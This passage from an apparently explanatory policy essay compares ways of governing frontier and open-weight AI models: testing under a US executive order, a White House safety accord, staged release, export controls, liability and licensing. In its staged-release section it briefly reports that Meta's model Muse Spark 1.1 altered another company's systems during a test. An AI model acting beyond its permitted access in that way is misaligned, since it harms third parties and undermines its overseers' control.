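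perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem for a limit on dangerous abilities, because a developer could use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at hacking while staying within the limit.

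### Government testing and the White House accord

Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model whose hacking abilities reach a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to such models for 30 days before deployment. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

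The 30 days come before release, when a warning is most useful. But the threshold concerns hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would not reach it.

The larger gap is that the framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported this in August, and also that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, believes the exemption covers Chinese open-weight models too, and attributes it partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models.

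Irreversibility argues for the opposite arrangement, with the strictest tests for the models that nobody can withdraw.

Testing open-weight models can still be useful even though users can strip out the safeguards, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model in that state. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the objection that such testing is pointless, arguing that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning or distilling them. That understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account.

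In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a broader set of promises, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

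The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

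Because the accord covers training, it could in principle catch a danger before a model is released or stolen. But it is voluntary, and although companies are supposed to fix the problems auditors find, it sets no level of danger at which they must withhold a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models signed it.

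### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Open-weight developers can do this too, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model further only after showing that it is safe enough. Neither the EU nor the American states require this, so the developer decides how long each stage lasts.

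Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. A case at Meta suggests that twelve days may be too short for problems to become public. Meta gave programmers access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, and on 5 August it disclosed that the model had altered another company's systems during a test. If Meta had published the weights after twelve days, outsiders would have learned of the incident about two weeks after the release, too late to object. MacCarthy reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version.

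Longer stages allow more time to find problems that show up in ordinary use, but they also delay the benefits of openness.

### Export controls and published weights

The US government used export law for the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that law is poorly suited to AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the order's legal basis. A foreigner who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

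Handing over model weights probably counts as a transfer of technology, but the rules exempt software that is already widely available. The Biden administration created a control category for model weights in January 2025, but it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it that November and says nobody had ever enforced it.

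An American developer can therefore probably publish frontier weights without an export licence. This is partly deliberate. According to the think tank CEPA, a Commerce Department agency advised in July 2024 against restricting the open-weight models then available, but wanted the government to keep the ability to impose restrictions later. A future licensing system would also have to deal with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends including free-speech protections either way.

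Export controls on chips take effect much earlier, before a foreign developer has trained its model. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Those companies could previously get around the controls by renting chips overseas.

Graylin and Rosenwasser object that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. This is limited evidence against the controls, since nobody knows how quickly the gap would have closed without them. Just Security takes the more moderate view that export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open-weight releases.

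China proposed its own export controls in a draft list of 16 October, which covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

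A licence for open-source exports, even a simplified one, could let Chinese officials stop a dangerous model before publication. This would be important because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But the draft's effect depends on which models the final list restricts and how closely officials examine applications. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared.

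China also requires companies to pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering generative AI to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models filed by the end of 2025. However, Özcan and colleagues say the underlying rules focus mostly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on dangerous new abilities.

### Liability after harm

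Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, but a developer that expects to pay damages may be more careful beforehand. It also doesn't require a legislature to predict which abilities will be dangerous. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and makes their manufacturers strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The United States has no federal law on liability for AI, but Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that its product is defective.

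Liability is the weakest deterrent for the largest harms, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets expects to earn $50 million by publishing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is 1% of its assets, or $10 million, so publishing looks profitable. Victims may also be unable to show which model an attacker ran on private computers.

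Compulsory liability insurance could help with the first problem, because an insurer that had to cover the damage would want to test the model before release. But the insurer would need enough money to pay for a catastrophe, and it would have no past cases from which to calculate a premium.

### Lawmaking time and the open-weight lag

For hacking, the open-weight lag is about five months. The binding laws all took much longer than that:

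| Rule | Start | In effect | Time taken | Number of five-month lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | Enforceable August 2026 | 63 months | 13 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 2 |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | First standards due January 2027 | 4 months | 1 |
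| US voluntary review | Ordered June 2026 | Framework due August 2026 | 2 months | Less than 1 |

The EU figure is a little unfair because the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but enforcement still began 44 months after that launch. California's figure leaves out the failed attempt to pass SB 1047 the year before.

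Only voluntary schemes took less than five months. Export orders can be even faster, as the June shutdown showed, but only when a government already has the legal power and the model is still closed. This record supports the claim that governments can't wait for a dangerous ability to appear and then pass a law in time.

Legislators can create a regulator's powers in advance and let it adjust the technical triggers later. The AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law. California instead requires a state department to recommend updates to its law's definitions each year, starting in 2027, which the legislature would have to enact.

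### Would licensing protect large companies?

Many start-ups and supporters of open weights fear that licensing would entrench the largest developers. Tests, audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If they cost, hypothetically, $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Large companies can also afford to lobby over what the licence requires.

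A rule that applied only to open releases could be even worse for competition, because it would burden the developers whose cheap models compete with the closed ones.

The usual response to concerns about the cost of testing is to exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Most start-ups adapt existing models rather than train frontier ones, and a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a few million for testing. An exemption based on the size of the training run is safer than one based on revenue, because a little-known company with wealthy backers could publish a frontier model before it had earned much.

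Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants binding tests, keeps its models closed, so it would lose little from limits on open release. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep duties narrow and apply the same tests to closed and open models, but not to exempt either kind.

### Would users switch to foreign models?

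A country's rules on open release bind its own developers most reliably. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but it can't prevent a developer in another country from publishing a model that Europeans then download. Opponents of restrictions therefore argue that limits on American open-weight models would mainly lead users to switch to Chinese ones.

Graylin and Rosenwasser offer some evidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, promising access without borders. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

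This shows that users will switch, but not that safety rules made them do so. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came from price and quality, since no American rule restricted open-weight models during that time. The June order concerned closed models and gave customers no warning. A predictable test before release might damage their trust much less.

MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the American market for every model, foreign or domestic. The government could enforce this through American cloud companies and hosting sites such as Hugging Face. Enforcement would keep most businesses away from a banned model and remove the advantage of switching to a foreign one. A determined attacker could still find a copy. MacCarthy accepts that enforcement abroad would need international cooperation, particularly with China.

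Without such cooperation, a national restriction improves safety only until a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model. For hacking, that currently takes some months. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban by one country, but much weaker against a short delay for a model that would be the most dangerous one anyone could download.
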